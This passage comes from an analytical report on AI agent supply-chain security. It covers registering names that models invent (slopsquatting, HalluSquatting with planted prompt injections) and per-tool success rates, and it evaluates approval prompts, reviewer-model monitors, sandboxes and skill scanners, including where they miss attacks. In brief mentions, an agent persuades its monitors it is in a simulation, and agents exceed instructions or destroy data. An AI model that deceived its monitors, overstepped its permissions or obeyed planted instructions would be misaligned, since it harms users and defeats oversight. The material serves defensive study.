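Only the agents' makers could fix Plugin4Shell. AIR points out that no marketplace could have done so, because the missing check was in the agent. AIR reported the flaw in June. By the public disclosure in September, according to Trent, Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents, Microsoft had not yet released a fix for Copilot, and Google had retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it and directed users to another product, Antigravity. Whether a company using reviewed and pinned plugins was protected therefore depended on whose agent it used.

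Deployers can rarely repair a component, but they decide what it can access. In the Supabase case, whoever set up the developer's assistant could have given it a narrower credential, which would have made the hidden instructions much less effective. The deployer may also be the only party that can see the consequences, for instance when an altered refund tool means the shop's bank statement doesn't match its orders.

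One party's checks cannot easily replace another's. Chu argues that a control in one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to a different layer, so a registry's scan provides no assurance about the agent that installs the skill. The law also does not clearly divide responsibility among the parties. Gaire and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act assigns duties based on who provides a system and who uses it. With MCP, one company may supply the agent, a second the data and a third the tool, and it is unclear which of them is liable when the combination causes a loss.

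## 2024 to 2026: invented names that attackers can register

An agent can also fetch a component that nobody chose, when the model makes up the name of a package, code repository or website that an attacker has already registered. This attack needs both of NIST's risks, confabulation and value-chain risk. The request fails if nobody has registered the invented name, and the attacker's package will probably sit unused if no model invents its name.

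Suppose a programmer at the shop asks a coding agent for code that converts refunds into other currencies. The agent writes the code and tries to install a currency package with a plausible name that the model made up. If an attacker has already registered that name, the attacker's package is installed and the log shows a successful installation. Programmers call registering these invented names slopsquatting. It differs from typosquatting, in which attackers register misspellings of popular names and wait for a person to mistype one.

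### The first large study of invented packages

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues released *We Have a Package for You!* in June 2024 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Most later work uses this study for comparison. The researchers gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript. About half the tasks were questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

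The models produced 576,000 code samples. Code alone does not always reveal which package it needs, so the researchers collected any installation commands and asked each model twice per sample which packages to install. They then checked the names against complete lists of PyPI and npm packages from January 10, 2024.

Of the 2.23 million package names the models generated, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. This is a share of package names, not of code samples. The true share of invented names may be slightly higher, because the check would have counted an invented name as real if an attacker had already registered it.

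Rates also varied widely between models, so the overall rate of 19.7% is a poor guide to any particular one. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, averaged 5.2%, and the open models averaged 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, while two versions of CodeLlama had rates above one third, according to the security company Socket. With more commercial models in the sample, the overall rate would have been lower.

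Few of the invented names looked like typing errors. Among the invented Python names, 13.4% were within two characters of a real package name, and 48.6% were at least six characters away. A filter that looks for misspellings of popular packages would miss most of them. Some came from confusion between languages, since 8.7% were real JavaScript packages.

The researchers also reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. For 43% of the prompts, the same name came back all ten times, and for 39% it never came back. Restricting the models to their most probable words did not help, probably because the invented name was often the most probable answer. But 81% of the invented names came from only one model.

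### Rates for newer models

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models. The share of invented names ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best rate had barely changed since 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo did at least as well. DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in the group, had a rate of 4.80%, a large improvement on its predecessors. Stronger models released since April may have lower rates.

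Small models still do much worse. In August 2026, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* reported an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, several of them small open ones. A small Qwen model invented 63.1% of the packages it recommended for Rust. A company that runs a small model on its own machines to save money or protect its data may not get a rate as low as 4%.

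These rates also depend on what researchers count as an invention. The 24.7% would have been 32.3% if the paper had counted modules that come with Python. Churilov lowered his figures by about a fifth in November, mainly because earlier versions had counted correct imports as inventions when a package's import name differed from its registered name. He tested models without search tools, so his rates describe names the models produce from memory.

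### Why repetition matters more than the overall rate

An attacker who registers one name benefits only when an agent asks for that name. For each registered name:

**expected wrong fetches = requests × probability of that one invented name × share not blocked**

"Requests" means the number of times people ask agents for something that might lead to the name. The probability is an average over the models and wordings people use. The last factor is the share of attempts that get past every check, such as a programmer looking up the package first. Because this calculation gives an average rather than the chance of at least one error, it does not assume that errors are independent, as the calculation for errors over a long task does.

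In a hypothetical example, model A invents names five times as often as model B, but model B always invents the same name.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of requests that produce an invented name | 20% | 4% |
| Different invented names, all equally likely | 2,000 | 1 |
| Probability of any one invented name | 0.01% | 4% |
| Share not blocked | 50% | 50% |
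| Expected wrong fetches for one registered name | 0.5 | 200 |

An attacker who registers one name would get 400 times as many fetches from model B as from model A, even though model B has the lower overall rate. The attacker could expect 1,000 fetches from registering all 2,000 of model A's names. Registration on PyPI and npm is free, but the registries could more easily notice that many new packages.

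Real inventions fall between these two extremes. Churilov found 2,282 different invented names, and all five of his models invented 104 of them. Those 104 are under 5% of the different names, but they account for about 42% of all the times a model gave an invented name. An attacker could not register all 104. Four belong to a part of npm where only one organisation can publish, and PyPI's security team told Churilov that outsiders could register only 41 of the PyPI names on an earlier, longer list.

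*WildCode Revisited* (2025) gave newer models prompts from real conversations. Of the 325 JavaScript packages the models named, 21 did not exist, and each of those 21 appeared only once. This does not contradict the 43% in the 2024 study, which ran the same prompts repeatedly. A model might invent the same name every time somebody asks a particular question, but the name would still appear only once in a collection that contains the question once. The result does suggest that an attacker needs a name that models invent in response to a question many people ask.

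### Repositories and skills

Agents also have to supply names for things other than packages. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (July 2026), Spira, Cohen and colleagues tested this with code repositories on GitHub and skills on ClawHub. In the attack they call adversarial hallucination squatting, or HalluSquatting, an attacker registers a name that models tend to invent and puts a prompt injection there. Indirect prompt injection usually requires some way to reach the victim, such as an email, but here the agent fetches the attacker's text itself. The researchers argue that an attacker could use this method to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, though they did not build one themselves.

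GitHub identifies a repository by its owner and name. People often give an agent only the name, so the model has to fill in the owner. The researchers asked six models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) for the addresses of 15 repositories, 100 times each. The models gave a wrong address 92.4% of the time for ten popular repositories from 2025 and 0.9% of the time for five famous ones from 2013 to 2018.

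An attacker can exploit only some wrong addresses. In 27% of the runs on recent repositories, the model named an owner that did not exist, so anyone could have registered that name. Many other answers named an existing account unconnected to the project. An attacker could not register those names, but the agent might still download the wrong code.

Error rates varied widely between applications. In Cursor CLI, the command-line version of Cursor, four models got only 1.5% to 8% of the recent repositories wrong, because they usually searched before downloading. Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors there, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, which searched much less often, got an average of 71.5% wrong. In Gemini CLI, 82% of the usable addresses were wrong.

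The researchers then tested the full attack on nine applications: six coding assistants and three personal assistants that install skills from ClawHub. They used one recent repository for the coding assistants.

| Application | Fetched the researchers' copy | Whole attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 7 of 20 | 20–25% |
| Cursor CLI | 17 of 20 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI | 10 of 20 | 20–35% |
| Windsurf | 20 of 20 | 65% |
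| GitHub Copilot Chat | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Cline | 11 of 20 | 45% |
| OpenClaw | 8–10 of 10 | 40–100% |
| ZeroClaw | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| NanoClaw | 10 of 10 | 100% |

The ranges reflect different models and different harmful instructions. The columns differ because agents that fetched the copy did not always carry out the planted instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cursor fetched the copy in 7 of 20 trials and carried out the instructions in 5 of those 7, or 25% of all trials.

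Skills produced higher rates than repositories. OpenClaw running Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an unregistered identifier in 127 of 140 trials, ten for each of 14 skills. However, the researchers picked skills with names that seemed easy to get wrong, so the result does not apply to all of the more than 56,000 skills on ClawHub.

### Transfer between models

An attacker usually can't tell which model a victim uses, so a name that several models invent is more useful to register. For one popular skill, four models produced the same unregistered identifier in 38 of 40 trials. For the repository in the full attack tests, five of the six models gave the same wrong address in 76% to 87% of direct queries.

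Most invented names don't transfer between models, but the few that do can come up very often. The models gave 1,616 different addresses for the ten recent repositories, and only 18 of these were both open to registration and common to two or more models. This fits the 2024 finding that most invented packages each came from only one model.

### Harmless copies and the vendors' replies

An ethics board approved the experiments in advance. Spira and colleagues uploaded copies of the original skills and repository under the names they registered on the public registries, so that anyone who fetched one by accident would get working software. According to their ethics statement, they added the harmful instructions only on their own test machines, but their description of the repository experiment suggests that the registered repository briefly contained those instructions. They removed all the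 copies afterwards.

Using harmless copies protected other users but left part of the attack untested, because GitHub and ClawHub scan for malicious content and the copies contained none. AIR's test skill got past such scanners in June, but the success rates still depend on the attacker's version staying online long enough for someone to fetch it.

Most of the companies considered the problem someone else's responsibility. GitHub replied that letting people create repositories under available names was expected behaviour. Anthropic classified the report as an issue with model output in other companies' products, and OpenClaw considered it outside its security policy because a trusted user had installed the skill. Google filed a bug with its product team. ClawHub agreed that invented names were a supply-chain risk, but said its reviews would block malicious releases.

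### "Up to" figures and recently published resources

The paper's abstract gives rates of "up to 85%" for cloning repositories and "up to 100%" for installing skills. These are the highest results among many combinations of model, application and resource. For example, Cursor CLI fetched the copy in 17 of 20 trials (85%), but Cursor and Copilot Chat each did so in only 7 of 20. When each coding assistant is counted once, the copy was fetched in 72 of 120 trials, or 60%.

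Windsurf fetched the copy every time, exceeding the 85% rate. In 53 of the 60 combinations of model and recent repository, the model never gave the correct owner in 100 direct queries. The 85% rate comes from 17 successes in only 20 trials, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The 60% average doesn't predict the rate in ordinary use, because it comes from a single repository that the researchers chose for being popular and recent.

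Recently published repositories are most exposed because a model can recall an owner only if that owner was in its training data. A project that became popular after the data was collected gets many requests, and the model is likely to give a wrong name for it, so two of the three factors in the formula are high. Spracklen and colleagues had already found a smaller effect with packages, where questions on recent topics raised the rate of invented names by about 10%.

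Age may not explain the whole gap between 92.4% and 0.9%. Each of the old repositories had more than 180,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, while the recent ones had between about 8,000 and 51,000. The models might also have done badly on obscure old projects. Newer models will probably know the repositories from 2025, but they will have the same difficulty with repositories that became popular after their own training.

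Age matters less for skills. Spira and colleagues attribute those errors to how assistants interpreted the installation instructions and to differences between a skill's displayed title and its registered identifier, and an agent can misread a title however long the skill has existed.

### Invented web domains

Web addresses have the same weakness, and attackers have registered some that researchers had already seen models invent. On June 30, 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Phantom Squatting*, a study of 913 brands. The researchers put 685,339 questions about the brands' websites and services to two small, cheap models from 2025 and collected 2.1 million different addresses.

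About 37% of the addresses did not work. Half of these were missing pages on real websites, whose domains an attacker cannot register. Unit 42 counts about 250,000 domains that anyone could register, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that only 10.8% of the dead addresses, or about 87,600, had an entirely invented domain. The questions deliberately exploited the models' known weaknesses, so the 37% rate does not apply to ordinary use.

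Unit 42 put the unregistered domains on a watch list. It says in its summary that attackers registered predicted domains 18 to 51 days after it detected the names, although the shortest interval among the cases it lists is 23 days. In that case, both models had produced a domain resembling a postal service's online marketplace on March 8, 2026. An attacker registered it 23 days later and put up a fake shop that collected payment details. In the longest case, an attacker registered the domain after 51 days and used it to distribute a malicious Android app. The other three cases took 35, 40 and 45 days.

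The intervals are long enough for a brand to buy the domain first, but they don't show how often the predictions come true. The company describes a handful of correct predictions from a watch list of about 250,000 domains and doesn't say how many of them attackers registered in total.

The cases also don't show that the attackers got the names from a model. Several of the domains combine a brand with an ordinary word such as "login" or "business", which a phisher might easily choose without help. In a sixth case, involving a bank in the United Arab Emirates, the attacker had registered the domain 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. This is evidence that such names are predictable, as Unit 42 says, but it also means that a match between a model and an attacker can be a coincidence. Investigators found signs that the attacker behind the fake marketplace had used an AI coding assistant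 to build the site, but they did not report that the assistant had suggested the domain.

The report also does not identify anyone who reached one of these sites because a model sent them there. An agent would face a different danger than a person would, because it could read hostile instructions on the page even if it never entered a password. Unit 42 describes that possibility but has not observed an example.

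### Laboratory demonstrations and observed harm

The evidence is strongest for the first two steps, invention and registration. Churilov found that somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented package names in his study, about 1%, within roughly six months. One of the 25 packages had contained malware, which npm removed. He did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or to people protecting the names from attackers.

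His list of the names that all five models invented was public by mistake for those six months, which created an unplanned test of whether publishing names attracts attackers. Somebody registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% of each. The groups were small, however, so the main comparison could have detected only a rise from 1% to about 10.5% or more.

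The models also suggested the names of at least 23 other packages that had contained malware before the registries removed it. Those names existed before the experiment, so the models may have learned them from their training data. They are still a risk if a registry lets someone register them again.

There is also evidence that people or programs will fetch an invented package. tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026) reports that a researcher registered an invented Python name as an empty package, which was then downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. The count does not show how many of those downloads came from a model's suggestion.

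The closest thing to a real attack on a user is a second-hand story. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) reports that a coding agent recommended an invented package to an engineer at the software firm Softjourn, and that an attacker had already filled it with malware. The firm required staff to check such packages by hand, and the engineer stopped after seeing that the project was a few days old and had almost no downloads. The account appears on the website of a company that works on AI, and it is weak evidence unless Softjourn confirms it.

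A similar case from August 2026 did reach company networks, but the names came from a different source. Many websites publish a file called `llms.txt` to guide AI agents, and some of these files referred to packages that nobody had registered. Researchers registered such names, and TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that agents then installed the researchers' code inside corporate networks. The researchers found unclaimed references on 120 domains. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) says a Fortune 500 company's agent contacted their server in less than an hour. The agents had followed published documentation, so this was a value-chain failure without confabulation, but it shows that agents in companies will install a newly registered package.

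| Case | Source of the name | Who registered it | Did anyone fetch it? | Reported victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Python package | A model | A researcher | Yes, but requesters unknown | None |
| HalluSquatting | Models | Researchers | Yes, in their own tests | None |
| Churilov's package with malware | Models | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Unit 42's domains | Models, and possibly the attackers' own guesses | Attackers | Unknown | None linked to a model |
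| Softjourn, second-hand | An agent | Reportedly an attacker | No, the engineer stopped | None |
| `llms.txt` files | Website documentation | Researchers | Yes, inside companies | None |

No case in the table combines an attacker, an invented name and a confirmed victim. But such an attack would be hard to recognise afterwards, so some may have been missed. The shop's log would show that its coding agent requested a currency package and that the package installed correctly. An investigator who found malware in the package would probably classify the incident as an ordinary malicious package, unless somebody also checked where the agent got the name.

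## Controls for agents that act, and what tests of them show

The shop can catch a bad refund at several points. Ordinary code can reject the call, a person or a second model can refuse it, and narrow permissions can limit the loss. Afterwards, the shop can compare the payment record with what the customer asked for. Other controls apply earlier, when the shop chooses the software behind `issue_refund`. Researchers have tested some of these controls on thousands of cases but have barely tested others.

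### Checking the tool and its arguments

The simplest control is a short piece of code that checks each tool call before it runs. It confirms that the tool exists, that the arguments fit the schema and that the order is in the shop's database, which takes a database lookup. This stops calls to an invented tool, such as `refund_customer`, and calls with an invented order number that matches no order. But if the model invents the order number A-4417 and it belongs to another customer's order, the call passes the check.

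The shop can close part of this gap by requiring every argument in a tool call to appear in the customer's messages or an earlier tool result. *EVA-Bench* uses this test to separate fabricated arguments from grounded ones. The shop can also require that the order belong to the signed-in customer. The first check catches a made-up order number, and the second prevents a refund to a stranger. Neither helps when a customer has two recent orders and the agent picks the wrong one, because the lookup returned both order numbers and both orders belong to her.

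For software packages, an existence check is weaker still, because an attacker can register an invented name so that it passes. In 2025 the security company Trend Micro gave coding agents 100 web-development tasks. Checking names against a live package index let the fewest invented packages through, but it didn't stop them all. A list of approved packages is stricter. If the shop's coding agent can install only packages on the list, it can't install an invented one, even if an attacker has registered the name. But programmers have to wait for approval whenever they need a new package.

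### Searching before fetching

An agent that looks up a repository before downloading it gets the address right far more often than one that relies on memory. When Spira and colleagues tested Cursor CLI, 93.4% of the addresses were correct in runs with a web search, while 99.1% were wrong in runs without one. The agent skipped the search in 32% of the runs that produced an address.

How often an agent searched depended on the model and on small differences in wording. When the prompt was "clone" followed by the name of one repository, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 95% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none. When asked to print the command for cloning the same repository, Gemini searched in 10% of runs and Sonnet in 80%. Users can't be expected to know which phrasing will lead a model to search.

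Spira and colleagues therefore propose that developers make the search compulsory. They suggest giving the agent's planner worked examples in which a search comes first, watching for requests that contain words such as "clone" and "install", and changing the fetch tool so that it cannot run without a preceding search. Changing the tool seems most dependable, because examples only make a search more likely. The researchers did not test any of the three.

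Agents would still make errors if they were required to search. One repository, `antigravity-manager`, shared its name with other projects, and agents got it wrong in about half of the runs even when they always searched. Skills are a harder case because ClawHub's search ranks them partly by their descriptions, which an attacker can write to match a likely request. For three skills with Chinese documentation, the top ten results for an English request did not include the real skill.

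### Asking a person to approve

Human approval can in principle stop any bad action, including a refund for the wrong one of two real orders, but only if the approver reads the request and has enough information to judge it.

Both conditions often fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, an April 2026 study of 290 reports about agents and files, found that user review contributed to 105 of the problems. The study attributes 80 of these to automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and 31 to prompts that did not explain what the command would do (some reports had both faults). A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products are raw commands like this, on a single line.

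The largest measurement comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the coding agent and, partway through, received one prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. The refusal rate was 13.6% overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. All the testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose.

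*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a much higher figure for people outside the software industry. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. It probably helped that they had only 18 prompts, written in plain language. The figure also understates how careful they were, because some of the unrequested actions were welcome. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it announce their trip publicly.

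Rules set in advance did not help. Another group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and blocked about 40% of the overreach. They chose "ask" in 114 of 140 cases, which put off the decision until the prompt appeared, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. They still felt as much in control as the others. A third group saw only the actions that a model had not already allowed. The model flagged all seven overreach actions, but the participants still approved 46% of them.

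Approval also takes time. Yan's first group spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. At that pace, a shop with 1,000 refunds a day would need someone to spend more than two hours approving them, and few people would still be reading the prompts by the end.

Users may pay more attention when asked to make fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents. Some of that gap must exist because plans are more debatable than routine commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the whole task.

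The shop could follow the same logic by paying small refunds automatically and asking someone to confirm those above 100 euros. The confirmation request should show the item, the amount and the customer's complaint, all taken by the shop's software from the database and the original message. If the agent wrote the summary, it would repeat any misreading of the order, and the person checking it would see nothing inconsistent. The customer is often the best person to ask because, unlike an employee, she knows which lamp broke.

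### Letting a second model approve

Anthropic responded to careless approval by handing most approval decisions to a reviewer model. This feature, auto mode, became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. A quick filter examines each action that could do real damage, and a slower stage reconsiders anything the filter flags, reasoning step by step. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

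The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot use them to persuade the reviewer, as Mythos 5 persuaded the monitors that accepted its claim to be in a simulation. It also removes tool results, because prompt injections arrive in them, but this makes confabulation harder to detect. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123" that the user never named, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. A call to refund order A-4417 would present the same problem, although the few lines of code that trace arguments would resolve it immediately.

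Measured error rates depend a great deal on the test:

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| 52 real cases in which Claude exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic improved the reviewer | 7% |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous infrastructure tasks | 81% |

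The first four figures are Anthropic's own. The 17% miss rate amounts to about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of those misses, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. False alarms were rare, at 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

The 81% comes from an outside stress test, which Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports second-hand. The test used deliberately ambiguous cases, so it is weak evidence of how often the reviewer fails in ordinary work. But it did find a structural gap. The agent made many risky changes by editing files, and these never reached the reviewer because auto mode allows edits inside a project on the grounds that people can inspect them later in version control. That is reasonable for a draft web page, but less so for a file that controls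 a live system.

Anthropic advises against using auto mode as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Its comparison of the model with testers still strongly favours the model, which blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that the model allowed.

A second model may also make the same factual error as the first. Spira and colleagues found that models from different companies can invent the same repository address, and a reviewer relying only on its training would probably rate such an address as plausible. None of these studies measured how often a reviewer repeats the first model's error. The remedy is to give the reviewer outside evidence, such as a search result or the order record.

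### Limiting what the agent can reach

Permissions work even when nobody is paying attention. The shop could give its agent a payment key that can refund at most 50 euros at a time and 500 euros a day. This would not stop the agent from inventing an order number, but it would cap the shop's loss. Larger legitimate refunds would have to wait for a member of staff.

Somebody has to translate such limits into rules about particular tools, and tool names often don't reveal what the tools do. Yan built a program in which Claude Sonnet 5 reads each tool's description and sorts the tool by consequence, such as spending or deleting. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category, the program let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person cut the misses to 11%. The test tools were harder to classify than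 average, but their descriptions were honest, and a malicious server could describe its tools falsely.

A sandbox enforces limits on the software itself. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) introduces one for tool servers, which usually run with all the permissions of the person who started them. Each server comes with a manifest, a short file modeled on Android app permissions that lists the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or connecting to the internet. When the server first runs, the user narrows each general permission to a specific folder or web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that blocks all other access.

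The container might allow the shop's refund tool to contact only the payment provider. If somebody altered the tool, the container would stop it from copying customers' details to another address, but not from paying the wrong account through the same provider.

The researchers' tests show the same division. They ran a server of their own that tried to steal a login key, and 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped nine attacks from the public collections. Some examples:

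| Attack | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A map server secretly switches to an attacker's address | Blocked | The address was not on the permitted list |
| A weather tool's description changes after approval and tells the agent to read secret settings | Blocked | The server had no access to those files |
| A time server's description tells the agent to send cryptocurrency through an attacker's account | Missed | The payment used a permitted connection |
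| An attacker slips a database command into a chat server's input | Missed | The server needed the database to work |

AgentBound stopped every attack that tried to use system resources outside the permitted limits, but this is nearly true by definition. The number of attacks that stayed within those limits is more informative. The researchers wrote or checked the permission manifests by hand for these tests, so the results do not show the effect of mistakes in the permissions.

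Those mistakes matter because the system is meant to generate manifests automatically. One model drafts five versions from the server's code and another merges them. Bühler and colleagues asked the developers of 96 popular servers whether the result was correct. Most never replied, and the headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on 21 verdicts, 17 of them favourable. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests for 48 servers, and 96.5% of the individual entries matched the generated ones. But most servers need only a few of the possible permissions, so most of the matches are permissions that both manifests leave out. The two manifests were identical for 28 of the 48 servers. Of the 29 mismatched entries, 23 were permissions that the generator had left out, which would make a server fail rather than expose anything.

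AgentBound adds little delay. Starting a server took 90 to 430 milliseconds longer, and each later operation took less than a millisecond longer. Upkeep is a bigger burden. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since every new capability needs configuring. AgentBound can contain only software that runs on the user's own machine. If the payment company hosts the tool server, the shop can restrict the key it hands over but not the code on that server.

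### Checking what happened, and undoing it

After the refund, the shop's software can fetch the payment provider's record and compare its order, amount and recipient with the customer's request. This catches a tool that returned "ok" without paying, and a full refund that went out because the agent omitted PayPal's optional amount. The software has to compare the record with the customer's request and not only with the tool call, because if the agent entered the wrong order in the call, the record will match it.

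The software should also read the record through a separate connection, because an altered tool server could return a false record as easily as a false "ok". The check adds one call per refund. It runs after the payment, so it can't stop that payment, but it can reveal the problem in time to prevent many more.

Detecting a false report requires comparing the agent's message with the log. A program can do this reliably if the message follows a set form. For example, the shop could let only its own software write the sentence confirming a refund, and only when the log contains a successful `issue_refund` call with a refund number. Free text is harder to check and usually requires another model. That model needs both the reply and the log, but the judge in Mohammadi's simulation did not have the log. A match between the message and the log does not show that the tool worked correctly.

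Undoing an action works well for data but poorly for money. A rollback restored the Replit customer's database. Backups help only if the agent can't reach them with its credentials, as it could at PocketOS. The shop may never recover a refund sent to a stranger, so it could hold each refund for an hour before sending it. The delay would give the other checks time to work but make every honest customer wait slightly longer.

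### Inventories, pinned versions and signatures

These controls address the software behind the tool, and none of them prevents a confabulation. NIST suggested an inventory in 2024, but inventories work less well for AI software than for older programs. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from the technology company Tencent, points out that many AI components are too new to appear in the usual vulnerability databases. Their version numbers are also irregular. One project uses build numbers such as "b7824", and others offer a "latest" version whose contents change over time, so a program that compares version numbers may wrongly report a component as safe.

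Pinning protects the shop only if the agent verifies what it receives, which the agents affected by Plugin4Shell failed to do. A pinned component also stops receiving security fixes until somebody reviews and approves a newer version. A digital signature proves who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not protect against a publisher who turns hostile.

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a proposed extension of the Model Context Protocol. Every user, agent and tool server would have to register and submit evidence, such as a hash of its code, to receive an identity code and a digital credential. The agent and the server would verify each other before exchanging anything. Each call would carry a record of who authorised it and how risky it is, and a separate policy program would allow it, refuse it or attach conditions. For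 the shop, a condition might be that refunds above a certain amount require a verified human in the chain of authorisation.

The server would also sign a log entry for every call. Investigators could then compare an agent's claim about a refund with an entry that the agent cannot edit. The signature proves which server made the entry, but a compromised refund server could sign a false one.

Hou and colleagues match 26 threats to parts of their design and work through an example, but they do not attack a working system or give any error rates. The design relies on the registry's version history to prevent undetected changes to tools. How well that works would depend on how the registry confirms that a remote server is running its registered code, which is the hardest thing for an outsider to observe. SMCP would also help only where both the agent's maker and the server's operator adopt it,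 and the author of a free tool has little reason to register it.

### Scanning skills before installation

A scanner checks a skill for signs of malice before the agent loads it. One such scanner, SkillGate (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), first searches the skill's text for 530 suspicious patterns, such as a command that reads stored passwords. If it finds none, it lets the skill through. Otherwise it sends the passages around each match to a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, which decides whether they are dangerous.

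The researchers tested it on 1,500 real skills that they treated as harmless and 150 malicious ones written for the purpose, and compared it with two other scanners:

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawVet | 89.3% | 50.4% |
| Cisco's SkillScanner, medium severity and above | 47.3% | 17.4% |
| Cisco's SkillScanner with a model | 18.0% | 0.73% |
| SkillGate's patterns alone | 90.0% | 27.1% |
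| SkillGate's model reading every skill in full | 80.4% | 1.76% |
| SkillGate as designed | 76.9% | 1.13% |

Adding the model made SkillGate usable, because people would soon switch off a scanner that flags a quarter of all harmless skills. It also made SkillGate miss more malicious skills. The patterns had matched 135 of the 150 malicious skills, but the model then cleared about 20 of those, overruling correct warnings from ordinary code. A shop that installs few skills could reasonably have a person review everything the patterns flag.

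Malicious skills are much rarer in a registry than in the test, so a larger share of SkillGate's alarms would be false. If about 0.16% of skills are malicious, as in the analysis that Trent cites, then for every 100,000 skills scanned SkillGate would catch about 120 malicious ones, miss nearly 40 and flag more than 1,100 harmless ones, which means about nine in ten alarms would be false. That may still be acceptable, since a user installs only a handful of skills and would rarely see an alarm.

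Scanning adds about 0.8 seconds per skill on average, and sending the model only passages cuts the text it reads by 77%. The bigger uncertainty is how well SkillGate would work against an attacker who knows about it. Yang and colleagues assumed the attacker does not, although they have published the patterns. A model that reads hostile text can also follow instructions in it, which is why Tencent's scanner treats everything it examines as untrusted.

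### Content that changes after review

In all these reviews, the reviewer or scanner can check only the text and code that exist at the time, but an agent may later load something else from the same place. AIR's test skill exploited this limit, and SkillGate would probably have passed it too, since the skill file itself contained nothing malicious.

Pinning solves this for files the shop can copy, but not for outside web pages, unpinned packages or remote services. An agent's software could store a fingerprint of each tool's description and require new approval whenever the description changes. That would expose a rewritten description, but not a change to the tool's code that leaves the description the same.

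Repeating the scan when the component is used narrows the gap. SkillGate can do this for content that arrives through a tool server, but each scan adds a delay. For everything else, the shop has to rely on controls that don't depend on knowing what the component contains. A payment key with narrow permissions limits a changed refund tool as effectively as the original, and the payment provider's record will show where the money went.

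### Naming rules for registries

Registries could prevent some attacks by controlling who may register a name. Spira and colleagues suggest that GitHub forbid two owners from using the same repository name, which would stop an attacker from publishing a second `librepods` under an invented owner. But this would be very disruptive, because programmers routinely copy a repository to their own account and keep its name. Also, once someone had named a repository with a common word, no other owner on GitHub could use that name.

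The researchers' other proposal is to register in advance the names that models are likely to invent and redirect them to the real project. For each of ten recent repositories in their data, the most common wrong address accounted for 9% to 35% of the models' wrong answers, and the top five for 24% to 84%. These figures are rough upper limits on what registration could cover, because some of the addresses belong to existing accounts and nobody else can register them. The approach looks more promising for skills, since reserving the single name `vetter` would have covered almost all of the researchers' attempts to install the popular skill `skill-vetter`.

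ClawHub told the researchers in May 2026 that it was considering reserved names of this kind, along with stricter checks on new skills whose names closely resemble existing ones. SMCP's registry would also reject deceptively similar names. But similarity checks work better against typing errors than against invented names, because few invented package names look like misspellings of real ones.

### Which controls cover which faults

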